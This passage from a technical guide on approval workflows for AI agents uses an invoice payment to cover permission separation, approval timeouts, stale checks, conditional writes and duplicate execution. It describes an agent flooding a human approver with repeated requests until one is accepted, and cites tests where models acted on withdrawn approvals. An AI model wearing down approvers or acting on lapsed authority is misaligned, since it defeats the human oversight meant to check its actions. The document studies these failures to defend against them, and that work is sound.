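### Four permissions to keep separate

Starting a run, changing its pending call, approving the call and resuming the run should require separate permissions. Otherwise, one person could change a call and then approve it, just as an accounts clerk who can both submit and approve invoices could pay a false one. An engineer who can edit saved state doesn't need permission to approve calls, and a job that restarts runs after a crash should never be able to approve a call.

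| Person or program | Start a run | Change the pending call | Approve | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Invoice agent | No | No; it can only propose a new call | No | No |
| Keller | No | Only by proposing an edit, which needs a new decision | Yes | No |
| Keller's deputy | No | Same as Keller | Only while the delegation is active | No |
| Support engineer | No | Yes, but any change cancels the open request | No | No |
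| Program that manages runs | Only when the clerk asks | No | No | Yes, after it finds a recorded decision |

Keller doesn't need permission to resume the run, because the managing program reads her answer from the approval record.

Enforcing these roles requires authorization, which determines what a caller may do, as well as authentication, which establishes who is calling. Agno, one of the audited frameworks, recently added authorization checks to two interfaces that had previously let requests through once the caller signed in, according to its *Authorize A2A and AGUI routes not just authenticate them*.

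Standards can leave the same gap. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that the published text of an MCP extension for long-running tasks doesn't require servers to check who is asking about a task. The accepted proposal had included that requirement. Without the check, anyone who learns a task's identifier may be able to use it. The invoice program should check the caller's role every time someone reads, answers, edits or withdraws a request.

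### When one agent asks another

The invoice agent might hand the payment to a separate payment agent using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for exchanges between agents. If the payment agent needs a person's approval, it can set its task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The invoice agent can then do the same with its own task, passing the request along until it reaches a person.

The state coordinates the work but doesn't authorize anyone to pay. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, quotes a clarification in the protocol's working draft that agents must not treat the change of state "by itself, as authorization for any particular operation." A credential obtained during the pause also doesn't cover later messages in the same task unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides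 for it.

Version 1.0 of the specification doesn't contain this clarification, but its rules are consistent with it. A2A leaves authorization to each implementation and lists human approval before a destructive action as one reason to enter the state. The credential should go directly to the agent that requested it, over a secure channel. If it passes through a chain of agents, each one can see it, so the specification recommends making it usable only by the requesting agent.

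Developers therefore have to build the authorization themselves. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports, for example, that version 1.1.0 of the A2A toolkit for Java added a way to control which users may act on which tasks. For the invoice, the payment agent should require an approval record that covers the exact payment, no matter how many agents relayed the request.

### Planning for no answer

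Default time limits can be far too short or missing altogether. AWS's tutorial stops the workflow after an hour, so the invoice request would end at 18:00 on Friday. Serverless Land's *Wait for callback* describes a workflow that waits indefinitely until someone returns the token. The company should set its own schedule, such as this one:

| Time | Action if the request is still open |
|---|---|
| Friday 17:00 | Send Keller the request |
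| Monday 11:00 | Remind her, with a link to the same request |
| Monday 16:00 | Let her deputy answer too |
| Tuesday 17:00 | Close the request without paying and tell the clerk |

The program should always treat silence as a refusal. A late payment may cost a fee, but an unauthorized one may be impossible to recover. If delay would be dangerous, as when an agent asks to shut down a failing machine, the program should contact more people sooner.

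The program should still record an expired request differently from a refusal, as CIBA does. The clerk can open a new request after an expiry, but after a refusal the agent shouldn't propose the same payment again until someone has dealt with Keller's reason. A deadline also limits how far the facts can change before she answers, though the program must still recheck them.

Keller or the company should name a deputy in advance to approve requests in her place. If the agent could choose the deputy, it might pick whoever approves most readily. The deputy needs a separate login and spending limit, and must not be the clerk who submitted the invoice. If Keller forwarded her link or lent her phone, someone else's decision would be recorded under her name. Once the deputy can also answer, the first recorded answer should close the request for both of them.

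**Withdrawal.** If Harlow Print cancels the invoice on Sunday, the clerk should be able to withdraw the request. The program should mark it as withdrawn on the server first and then update the notices, because an email already sent may stay in Keller's inbox. If Keller presses "Approve" later, she should see that the request is closed. CIBA has no message for canceling a request, so the program has to ignore any approval that arrives after withdrawal.

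With A2A, a client can correct or reject a request while the task is waiting. But the agent may continue as soon as it receives a credential, without waiting for another message, so the payment agent should check that the request is still open before it acts.

### Too many requests

An agent can wear down an approver by sending repeated requests until one is approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure protection against this in seven rows of their audit, and they found no limit on pending approvals in any of them. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending requests. Microsoft's toolkit, which the researchers tested separately, accepted 50 and leaves limits to the surrounding application.

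ASU has several limits:

- It shows one pending card per session and merges identical retries.
- It accepts at most six calls per minute from a session.
- It allows at most three pending approvals per user across all sessions.
- It locks out a requester after three refusals.

These limits help, but not enough. Against the simulated approver who sometimes missed a difference, flooding succeeded in every trial without the limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with them. These estimates are rough because each setting had only 20 trials, and the 95% interval for the default limits ran from 39% to 78%. The approver's error rates were also assumed.

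A simple calculation shows why limits can't solve the problem. If an approver wrongly accepts each request with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* independent requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.2, the chance of at least one mistake is 99% over 20 requests and still 49% over three. So the company also has to reduce *p*, for example with a clearer card, or have the program reject forbidden payments before Keller sees them.

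A retried payment has a different digest from the original because the invoice's descriptor includes a call identifier. To find duplicates, the program can compare the target, tool and arguments, and ignore the run, call and expiry. Two genuine payments of the same amount won't match because their invoice numbers differ. Keller should see one card for the duplicates, with a note such as "requested four times". Her approval should cover only the call on that card, and the program should cancel the other three calls.

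A cap can also block legitimate work. On a busy Friday, the agent might process 20 genuine invoices, and a limit of three pending approvals would hold up the rest. The program should keep the extra requests in a queue and show Keller how many are waiting. It should also set a limit for each agent, or one faulty agent could fill her queue and shut out the others. When an agent reaches the refusal limit, the program should stop that agent's requests and alert someone other than the approver.

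Asking less often may help, but only if the remaining questions cover the dangerous actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to say yes with each request in a ten-task session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent had to ask about everything and in 62% when it never had to ask. The rate was 31% when it had to ask only about amounts and new payees, but most of those attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The order of these results changed with how quickly the approver was assumed to tire, so a company should set its own threshold for requiring approval based on which requests its approvers refuse.

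## Checking what has changed during the wait

On Monday at 09:00, Keller's answer arrives through a channel the agent can't use, and the pending call matches the descriptor she approved. The payment may still be wrong, because these checks compare Monday's call with Friday's records. They don't cover Harlow Print's current bank details, the invoice's status or Keller's current authority.

### The gap between checking and paying

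On Friday at 16:58, the agent confirmed that the account ending in 0417 belonged to Harlow Print. The program relies on that result 64 hours later. If Harlow Print changes banks in between, the payment goes to the old account, even though the check was correct when the agent made it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of such flaws in language model agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is still true. The researchers tried three defenses on an agent that used GPT-4o:

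- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- Monitoring the agent's calls for risky pairs detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defenses reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. Both figures are probably too low, because the combined test relied on the automatic monitor, which missed most of the flaws the researchers had found by hand.

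Later work found the same flaw over even shorter gaps. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies browser agents, where a page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found only these two on the subject. Rashidi traces the flaw to a wider fault in agent design, that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever".

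Keller has to answer between Friday's lookup and Monday's payment, so no tool can combine the two into one step. But the program can repeat the lookup on Monday and combine that one with the payment.

### What can go out of date

| Kind of fact | Possible change over the weekend | Result if the program doesn't check again |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Harlow Print closes the account ending in 0417 | The money goes to the wrong place or comes back |
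| Prices and balances | Another payment leaves less than $4,200 in the company's account | The payment fails or causes an overdraft |
| Permissions | The company lowers Keller's approval limit to $3,000, or the clerk who started the run leaves | The company pays on authority that no longer exists |
| Credentials | Someone revokes the agent's access to the payment service | A saved token may still work |
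| Policy | Payments over $4,000 now need two approvers | The new rule doesn't apply |
| Reason for the task | Harlow Print cancels the order | The company pays for something it won't receive |

A change in the reason for the task is the easiest to overlook, because the account, the token and Keller's limit may all be unchanged. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes stale or excessive as a task goes on. An expiry time on a token solves only part of the problem, since the token may outlast the task. If the invoice agent has passed work to other agents, canceling the task must end their authority too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes freezing the authority behind a whole task at once and accounting for work already under way.

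Deployed products have had such faults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product executed. In the other five, an approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are in other products.

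### The chance that something has changed

A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose changes to a fact happen at random, at an average rate *r*. Divide the wait *T* into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − *rT*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rT*). The chance of at least one change is therefore:

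*P* = 1 − e^(−*rT*)

For a fact that changes once every 30 days on average, *r* is 1/30 per day. The wait is 64 hours, or 2.67 days, so *rT* is 0.089 and *P* is 8.5%. If the payment depends on four such facts that change independently, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − e^(−4*rT*), or about 30%.

| Average time between changes | Chance of a change in 64 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% |
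| 30 days | 8.5% |
| 7 days | 32% |
| 1 day | 93% |

The model assumes that changes occur at a constant rate, but few employees edit purchase orders on a Sunday, and many may do so on Monday at 08:30. Facts also change together. If another company buys Harlow Print, its name, bank account and contact person may all change on the same day. Some changes follow a schedule, such as the expiry of a token that always lasts an hour. The formula doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because a fraudster will choose the best moment. It also counts harmless changes.

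Even so, under this model, a short expiry time can't replace a new check. For a fact that changes about once a month on average, the approval would have to expire about seven hours after the lookup to keep the chance of a change below 1%. That is long before Keller returns to work. If the program instead repeats the lookup one second before it pays, the chance of a random change in that second is about 1 in 2.6 million.

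### References that depend on the moment

Agents often don't specify exactly what their saved notes refer to, so the notes can't be checked later. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in their agents' runs that depended on outside context. The most common were "now" (222 times), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83). For example, "pay at the current price" in a plan saved on Friday could refer to a different price by Monday.

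A setting in an outside service can cause the same problem. In a demonstration by Wu and colleagues, a Cline agent prepared a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. The mail service applied such rules to whichever mailbox was active. A real mailbox was active by the time the agent returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the call, so the service began forwarding real emails. The call should have named the mailbox, and the service should have rejected any call that didn't.

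The program can replace such references with exact values before it saves the state:

| Saved by the agent | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Pay now" | Pay by 10 November 2026, 17:00 UTC |
| "The current purchase order" | Purchase order 5512, version 4 |
| "Their usual account" | 6021 7735 0417, read from the vendor database on 6 November 2026 at 16:58 UTC |

These values can still go out of date, but the program can now compare them with Monday's. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for this in the agent systems they reviewed, so developers have to add the comparison themselves.

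### Models often miss the passage of time

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models use the date to decide when to check again. In the test conversations, the last question came after a short, medium or long delay, and people judged whether the agent should answer from earlier results or call a tool again. The researchers kept 3,016 cases with a clear preference and averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so that guessing would score 50%.

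Models did about as well as guessing without timestamps, and none scored above 65% even with a timestamp on every message. They both relied on outdated results and needlessly repeated lookups of facts that rarely change. Prompt instructions helped most models only a little, but further training on such cases looked more promising.

Newer models are better at some tasks but still unreliable, and a model that checks for changes in one application may not check in another. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed the location of a clinic session after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 bookings without help and in 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source. When the confirmation page showed the new location, the model succeeded in 15. On an insurance task, the same model checked the changed policy without help and succeeded all 10 times, while Claude Sonnet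 5 succeeded once.

Santos-Grueiro tested changes in authority more directly, telling five models to change a record only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the approval or another necessary fact changed. Each model was tested with no signal of the change, with a tool for looking up the status, and with a notice. The table shows how many of each model's 36 runs in each setup ended with an unauthorized change.

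| Model | No signal | Status tool | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 26 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs only) | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |

A status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but no other model did so in more than half of its runs. Notices worked far better, although Qwen often sent the change before a notice could arrive.

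Old tool results stay in the conversation and look as valid as new ones. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of at least 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent said an order of 60 didn't qualify. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of changing environments, lists acting on an outdated state as a dominant failure.

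Replacing one old value may not be enough. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle to recognize when one change should invalidate related memories. If Harlow Print has a new owner, for example, the agent should also check whether the company's saved payment terms still apply.

The program should therefore look up the facts itself on Monday, add the new values to the conversation with timestamps, and mark the old ones as replaced. It must also be able to block the payment regardless of the model's output.

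### Writes that fail if the facts have changed

A conditional write changes a record only if a stated condition holds at that moment. Because the database checks and writes in one operation, nobody can change the record in between. Web services offer this through a header called `If-Match`, which contains the version that the caller last read. Amazon's DynamoDB database accepts conditions on individual values. In the invoice program, the write might look like this:

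```
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'paying', run = '8802'
WHERE invoice = '2291'
  AND status = 'unpaid'
  AND amount_cents = 420000
  AND on_hold = false;
```

If the database reports one changed row, the program can continue. If it reports none, someone has paid, changed or blocked the invoice, and the program must stop before it contacts the bank.

A developer has to choose whether to check a version number or the facts that matter to the operation. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these methods on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They introduced a change in the gap before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

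| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Look up the facts, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the version is the same | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the stated conditions hold | 0% | 0% |

Looking up the facts first did not help here because the researchers placed every change between the lookup and the write. In a second test, changes arrived at random, as in the formula above. Unchecked writes were then unsafe in up to 66% of attempts, but a lookup just before the write reduced this to at most 0.2%. A simple recheck is therefore much better than none, but only a conditional write protects against changes made between the lookup and the write.

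Checking conditions looks best in the table, but it covers only the dangers the developer thought to list. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, including an approval that expired after the agent read it, and the condition check let the write through every time. The version check caught three of the five. It caught the expired approval only because the test recorded the expiry as a change to the record. In practice, an approval can expire without anyone editing a record, so the program has to compare the expiry time with a trusted clock.

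A version check is the safer default when a record rarely changes or the developer isn't sure which fields matter. For a purchase order that staff often annotate, it's better to check that the order is open, names Harlow Print and allows at least $4,200.

The program must also make its own record of the version number when it reads the data. When Zheng and colleagues instead used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of attempts made an unsafe change. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the version number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. When the program used its own record, no unsafe changes got through.

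Conditions that involve a second record need more care. In one test, the program could delete a file only if no other record referred to it. If another user was adding a reference at the same moment, the check missed it in all 100 trials. When both operations had to lock the file's record first, no unsafe deletions occurred. The invoice program could similarly lock Harlow Print's vendor record, check the account and mark the invoice as "paying" in one transaction. This works only if anyone who edits the account uses the same lock.

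The bank is outside this transaction, so a short gap remains before it receives the payment. The vendor database can protect the account by blocking edits while a payment to it is in progress.

### Authority at the moment of the effect

A version check on the invoice doesn't show whether Keller's approval still stands. If she withdraws it at 09:01, the invoice and its version stay the same, so a check with `If-Match` still succeeds. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes the change also checks the authority for it in the same operation. The rule requires at least one complete justification, *J*:

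∃*J*: Live(*J*) ∧ Current(*J*) ∧ Ready(*J*) ∧ Bound(*J*) ∧ Eligible(*J*)

| Condition | For the invoice |
|---|---|
| Live | Keller's approval hasn't expired, and nobody has withdrawn it |
| Current | The purchase order and bank account are still the ones it depended on |
| Ready | Any required earlier step, such as a second approval, has finished |
| Bound | The payment matches the approved descriptor |
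| Eligible | Nobody has canceled run 8802 |

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose Keller approves the payment under version 4 of the purchase order. The order then changes to version 5, and her deputy approves the payment under version 5 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each condition separately would find a live approval (Keller's) and an approval for the current version (the deputy's). It would then pay, although no live approval covers version 5.

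LangChain's standard approval feature doesn't check whether the relevant facts have changed before it executes an approved call. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the facts changed after the model proposed a call but before the approved call ran. LangChain ran the calls anyway, and all 28 of the resulting changes were unauthorized. Adding one check before the tool and another in the ticket service's own transaction blocked all 28. The model couldn't have prevented the errors because it had no turn between the change in the facts and the execution of the call.

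Carrying out one approved action can make the approval for the next out of date. Each of the five models proposed two changes to the same ticket, and a person approved both under version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid, but LangChain executed it anyway. The same could happen if Keller approved two invoices against one budget that covered only the first.

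The approval and the payment are often in different databases, so one transaction can't check both. The approval service can instead issue a short-lived permission for the exact payment, which the payment service checks and uses up as it makes the change. If Keller withdraws her approval after that, the payment can still go through until the permission expires. Santos-Grueiro proves that this can happen no later than τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the permission's lifetime and ε is the largest clock error. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. A lifetime of 100 milliseconds was too short for a busy desktop program, but at one second about 99% of payments to separate targets would have gone through, judging by the test's success rate for separate records.

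*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a similar check that compares the exact request with the approved one. If the approval depends on a version or lock, the outside service must enforce it. For services outside the program's own database, the paper counts a withdrawal of approval as in time if it comes before the program records the request as submitted. A later withdrawal can prevent further actions but can't recall the request. Keller's screen should therefore change from "Approved" to "Sent to the bank" when the program records the submission, so that she knows whether she can still cancel.

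### Proceed, refresh or ask again

The program should check the facts twice on Monday. The first check comes when Keller opens the card, before she decides. If the purchase order now allows only $3,900, she should see a new card that shows the change, instead of approving $4,200 and then getting a second request. The second check comes with the payment itself. Both can use the same rule:

| Finding | Action |
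|---|---|
| The descriptor matches, and every condition holds | Proceed |
| Something changed that affects neither the payment nor the approval, such as a note on the purchase order | Refresh the fact and repeat the check |
| The access token expired, but the agent still has permission to pay | Get a new token and repeat the check |
| The account, amount, policy or approver's authority changed, or the approval expired | Ask someone who now has authority, and show what changed |
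| Someone has paid the invoice, canceled the task or removed the agent's permission | Stop and tell the clerk |
| The program can't look up a necessary fact | Try again later, and don't pay from the saved value |

Ordinary code should refresh the values, because another model call takes time and the facts may change again. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) found that calling the model again could turn a successful click on a moving target into a miss, whereas updating the pending click avoided the delay. But updating a value can't fix an outdated decision, so if Harlow Print has a new account, Keller has to approve a new descriptor.

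An approval needs two deadlines, one for answering and one for using the answer. Keller can answer until Tuesday at 17:00, but the program might have only 15 minutes to pay after she answers. If the payment service is down for longer than that, the program should send her a new request instead of extending the deadline automatically, because an extension would apply her decision to facts she hasn't seen.

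*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking for approval again too often tires approvers, while asking too rarely lets agents keep using outdated authority. Strict rules can also stop useful work. In tests of AID-Guard, requiring an exact match with the approved list of actions reduced success on harmless tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points.

Checking the facts when Keller opens the card saves her more work than ignoring changes that don't matter, and the final check still protects the payment. Suppose a payment depends on four facts that each change once a month. By the formula, if the program checked only after she answered and asked again about every change, about 30 of 100 weekend approvals would need a second request. If only one change in five mattered and the program ignored the rest, about 7 would. If it also checked when she opened the card, and the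 payment followed within ten minutes, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would.

When the program refuses a call, it should give the agent the exact reason. Zheng and colleagues found that models retried the same unsafe change in 48.2% of cases when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The figure fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. For the invoice, the message might be "Not paid. Purchase order 5512 now allows $3,900."

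### Testing with harmful and harmless changes

Developers should test each harmful change alongside a harmless change to the same record. Each test needs two versions, one that makes the change during the wait and one that makes it between the last lookup and the write.

| Record | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor database | New bank account | New telephone number |
| Purchase order | Limit lowered to $3,900 | Delivery note added |
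| Approval | Keller withdraws it | Keller reads it again |
| Agent's access | Permission removed | Token replaced |

The harmful changes should never lead to a payment under the old approval, while the harmless ones should still lead to one payment of $4,200 without another request to Keller. If changing a telephone number blocks the payment, the version check covers too much. If a harmful change blocks the payment when made during the wait but not when made just before the write, the program is still checking and writing in separate steps.

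## Using each approval only once

Even if every fact still holds on Monday, the program can pay Harlow Print twice on one approval. Four different events can cause this or something close to it:

| Event | On Monday | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated delivery | Keller's phone loses its connection at 09:00 and sends the same "yes" again | Return the first result and do nothing else |
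| Concurrent resumes | Two servers each pick up her answer and resume run 8802 | Let one continue and stop the other |
| Second answer | Keller changes her mind at 09:02 and presses "Refuse" | Cancel the payment, or tell her that it has already gone to the bank |
| Revived approval | After the payment, a technician restores a backup made just before it | Keep treating the approval as used |

In each case the program finds an answer for run 8802 and has to decide whether to act on it.

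### A status that changes only once

Keller's approval record needs a status as well as a decision. For the invoice, the status starts as `open`, becomes `approved` when she approves the payment, and becomes `used` just before the program pays. It never goes back from `used` to `approved`.

ASU, the gateway that sends approval cards to a phone, makes the last change in a single operation and then executes the stored action. When Kodathala and colleagues removed this step from their formal model, the approval still matched the action and the phone's signature was still valid, but the agent could use one approval twice. A signature can't prevent this, because using an approval doesn't change its signature.

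*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that keeps decisions in a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not edit. Only one component holds the credential for the outside action, and it accepts each decision once per transaction. If a company wants to apply an earlier decision to an equivalent new case, the program adds a record that refers to the old one. That reference must lead back to a decision by a person or an approved rule, so one reuse can't justify another.

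The researchers tested this design by reconstructing its records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. They didn't run it in a live system, so the results don't show what happens when two workers compete for one approval.

### When the same answer arrives again

Many services promise to deliver each message at least once, which means they may deliver it twice. *Deduplication*, a guide from the communications company Twilio, warns developers that an internal error or a retry can produce a second copy. Copies have the same identifier, so developers can recognize them.

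Keller's answer can have an identifier too. Her phone should create it when she presses the button and send the same one with every retry. If the phone created a new identifier for each attempt, every retry would look like a new answer.

The server stores the identifier with the approver's decision and accepts each identifier only once. When a copy of the message arrives, the server returns the stored result, such as "Approved at 09:00. Payment sent to the bank." If a message has the same identifier but a different decision, the server should reject it as faulty.

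Frameworks may give the caller less information than this. In Khan's tests, LangGraph silently ignored a repeated answer to a completed run, while pydantic-graph raised an error. If Keller sees nothing on her phone, she may press the button again.

### When two workers resume at once

Checking whether an approval has been used doesn't help if two workers check before either of them updates the record:

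| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00.00 | Reads the record: approved, not used | |
| 09:00:00.01 | | Reads the record: approved, not used |
| 09:00:00.02 | Sends $4,200 to the bank | |
| 09:00:00.03 | | Sends $4,200 to the bank |
| 09:00:02.02 | Marks the approval as used | |
| 09:00:02.03 | | Marks the approval as used |

Afterwards, the record shows an approval that someone used, with no sign of the second payment.

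Khan measured how often this happens in LangGraph 1.2.9. Groups of 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 processes resumed the same paused run, with arrivals spread over at most 25 milliseconds. Khan tried 40 combinations of group size, spread and database, with ten trials each. Each trial had one approval and should have produced one effect, for a total of 400, but the processes produced 2,628.

In 36 of the 40 combinations, every process performed the approved action in every trial. In the other four, an average of at least 93.3% did. When 16 processes resumed at once, one approval produced 16 effects in all ten trials on both databases. No process reported an error.

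The fault occurred even on a small cloud machine with a single processor, where 320 trials produced 1,342 effects. Khan also had two processes resume the run with different answers, and each acted on its own answer. So if one worker had Keller's "yes" and another had a later "no", the first could send the payment while the second processed the refusal.

The risk lasts for as long as the approved step takes. Khan had four processes resume one run, and varied how long the step took and how far apart the processes arrived. The table shows the average share of processes that performed the action in tests with the SQLite database. The correct result is 25%, because only one of the four should act.

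| Length of the approved step | All at once | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost instant | 100% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If the bank takes two seconds to reply, a second worker that starts a second after the first will also pay. This can also happen when the workers run on separate machines. Khan tested two processes on separate machines that reached a five-second step 0.38 to 1.89 seconds apart, and both performed the action in all ten trials. In an earlier attempt with a two-second step, the slower machine arrived after the first had finished, and no duplicates occurred.

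### Claiming the approval first

A worker should claim the approval before it pays, using a conditional update:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'used', used_by = 'worker-a'
WHERE approval = 'A-117'
  AND run = '8802'
  AND status = 'approved';
```

As with the invoice record, the worker may continue only if the database reports one changed row.

When two workers send this update at the same time, the database makes one wait for the other. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, it then checks the `WHERE` conditions again on the updated row. The status is now `used`, so the second worker's update changes nothing.

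The worker must commit the claim before it contacts the bank. Otherwise, if it crashed after paying, the database would undo the uncommitted claim and the waiting worker would pay again. If the worker crashes between the claim and the payment, the approval is used but no payment has been made, so the program must find out what the bank received before anyone tries again.

The worker that loses should also leave the saved state unchanged. Losing means only that another worker is responsible for the payment, not that the payment failed. If the losing worker wrote "payment refused" into the conversation, the agent might propose the payment again.

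Khan's first attempt at a repair refused the second process when that process tried to save its answer. But LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is already running, so the refusal came too late to prevent the effect.

In the second attempt, each process had to claim the approval in the shared database when it loaded the paused run, before any step started. In all ten trials on each database, and in all ten trials with two machines, only one process performed the action. The other process got an error before it executed anything.

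This repair is part of REMIT, Khan's add-on for LangGraph, but it is off by default. LangGraph loads a run the same way whether a program is resuming it or only inspecting it, so an engineer who opened a paused run could use up its claim. Programs that only inspect a run have to specify this in their request. A separate approval record avoids this problem, because the `pay` step can claim the approval while other programs read the record freely.

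A queue can also prevent two workers from running on the same thread at once. LangChain's *Double texting* describes how the company's hosted service handles a second run on a busy thread. Open-source LangGraph doesn't have this feature. By default, the service holds the second run until the first finishes, but developers can have the service reject it instead.

A third option, interrupting the first run, is a poor fit for payments because a tool call may already have started, as LangChain warns. Even the default queue protects only requests that pass through it, so the payment still needs the conditional update.

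### Telling a retry from a second answer

A second answer may also be deliberate, for example when a developer returns to a stored question to try another outcome. That answer should start a fork, a separate branch of the run.

Khan's proof that a server can't tell this from a retry without a marker in the request compares two situations:

1. Keller answers "yes", the program performs the action, and her phone sends the same "yes" again by accident. The correct response is to do nothing.
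2. The history is exactly the same, but this time someone sends "yes" again on purpose to start a fork. The correct response is to start a new branch and perform the action once on it.

In both cases, the server receives the same message at the same time and has the same records. A server that follows fixed rules must respond the same way each time, so it gets one of the cases wrong.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the server does nothing with probability *p*, it handles a retry correctly with probability *p* and a deliberate second answer correctly with probability at most 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the server is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

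The proof doesn't apply if the request contains an identifier that stays the same on a retry and changes for a new answer, or if the service forbids one of the two situations. The invoice program should do both. Keller's phone sends an answer identifier, and the program never makes a second payment on the same approval, even if she actually presses "Approve" twice. If the company owes Harlow Print another $4,200, that payment needs its own request.

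For work where forks are useful, DBOS, the durable-execution engine that Khan also tested, has separate mechanisms for repeated messages and deliberate forks. A message can include an idempotency key, and a separate function starts a fork from a recorded step. When Khan created a fork with a different decision, the fork followed the new decision and performed its action once. Repeating an answer to a completed run had no effect.

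### When Keller changes her mind

A "no" after a "yes" can't be an exact copy, so the server knows that it is a new message. What should happen next depends on whether a worker has claimed the approval. The program can withdraw it with another conditional update:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'withdrawn'
WHERE approval = 'A-117'
  AND status = 'approved';
```

The refusal and the payment now both depend on changing the same status, and only one can succeed. If the refusal comes first, no worker can claim the approval. If a worker has already claimed it, the program should record the refusal, try to stop the payment if it hasn't left yet, and tell Keller the result.

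Khan's fork tests showed that LangGraph 1.2.9 follows the first "yes" even when a "no" comes later. It saves the "no" in its database, but when it prepares a step, it uses the answer already recorded for that step instead of the new one. The same rule ensures that a repeated "yes" gives the same decision, so Khan attributes the fault to a design choice rather than a mistake.

The result can be worse than an ignored refusal. In a live test, an agent's tool ran once after the first approval. Khan then sent an edited decision to the same question, and the tool ran again with the old value. If Keller tried to correct the amount to $4,000 this way, the company might make a second payment of $4,200. An auditor who checked only the saved answers would see her correction.

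Khan found the same fault in all five LangGraph releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. REMIT repairs it by hiding the old answer when someone deliberately returns to an earlier checkpoint, so LangGraph has to use the new one.

The available advice makes this fault easy to miss. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, returning to an earlier checkpoint always triggers the approval request again, and the run waits for a new answer. A reply in the forum thread *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume* suggests returning to the checkpoint and sending the new answer with the approval request's identifier. That advice is for the JavaScript version, but Khan found the same fault when sending answers this way in the Python version.

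The thread's other suggestion is to create a fork with an edited state first. Developers should test either method on their version. For the invoice, the `pay` step should read Keller's decision from the approval record and ignore any answer that LangGraph has stored. A correction to $4,000 changes the action descriptor, so it needs a new approval anyway.

### Approvals that a rollback restores

The conditional update doesn't prevent reuse if someone can restore the record it checks. Suppose the program keeps the approval's status in the checkpoint. At 09:00 the status is `approved`, and by 09:01 the program has changed it to `used` and made the payment. A colleague then restores the 09:00 checkpoint. The status is `approved` again, so the next worker can claim the approval and pay a second time.

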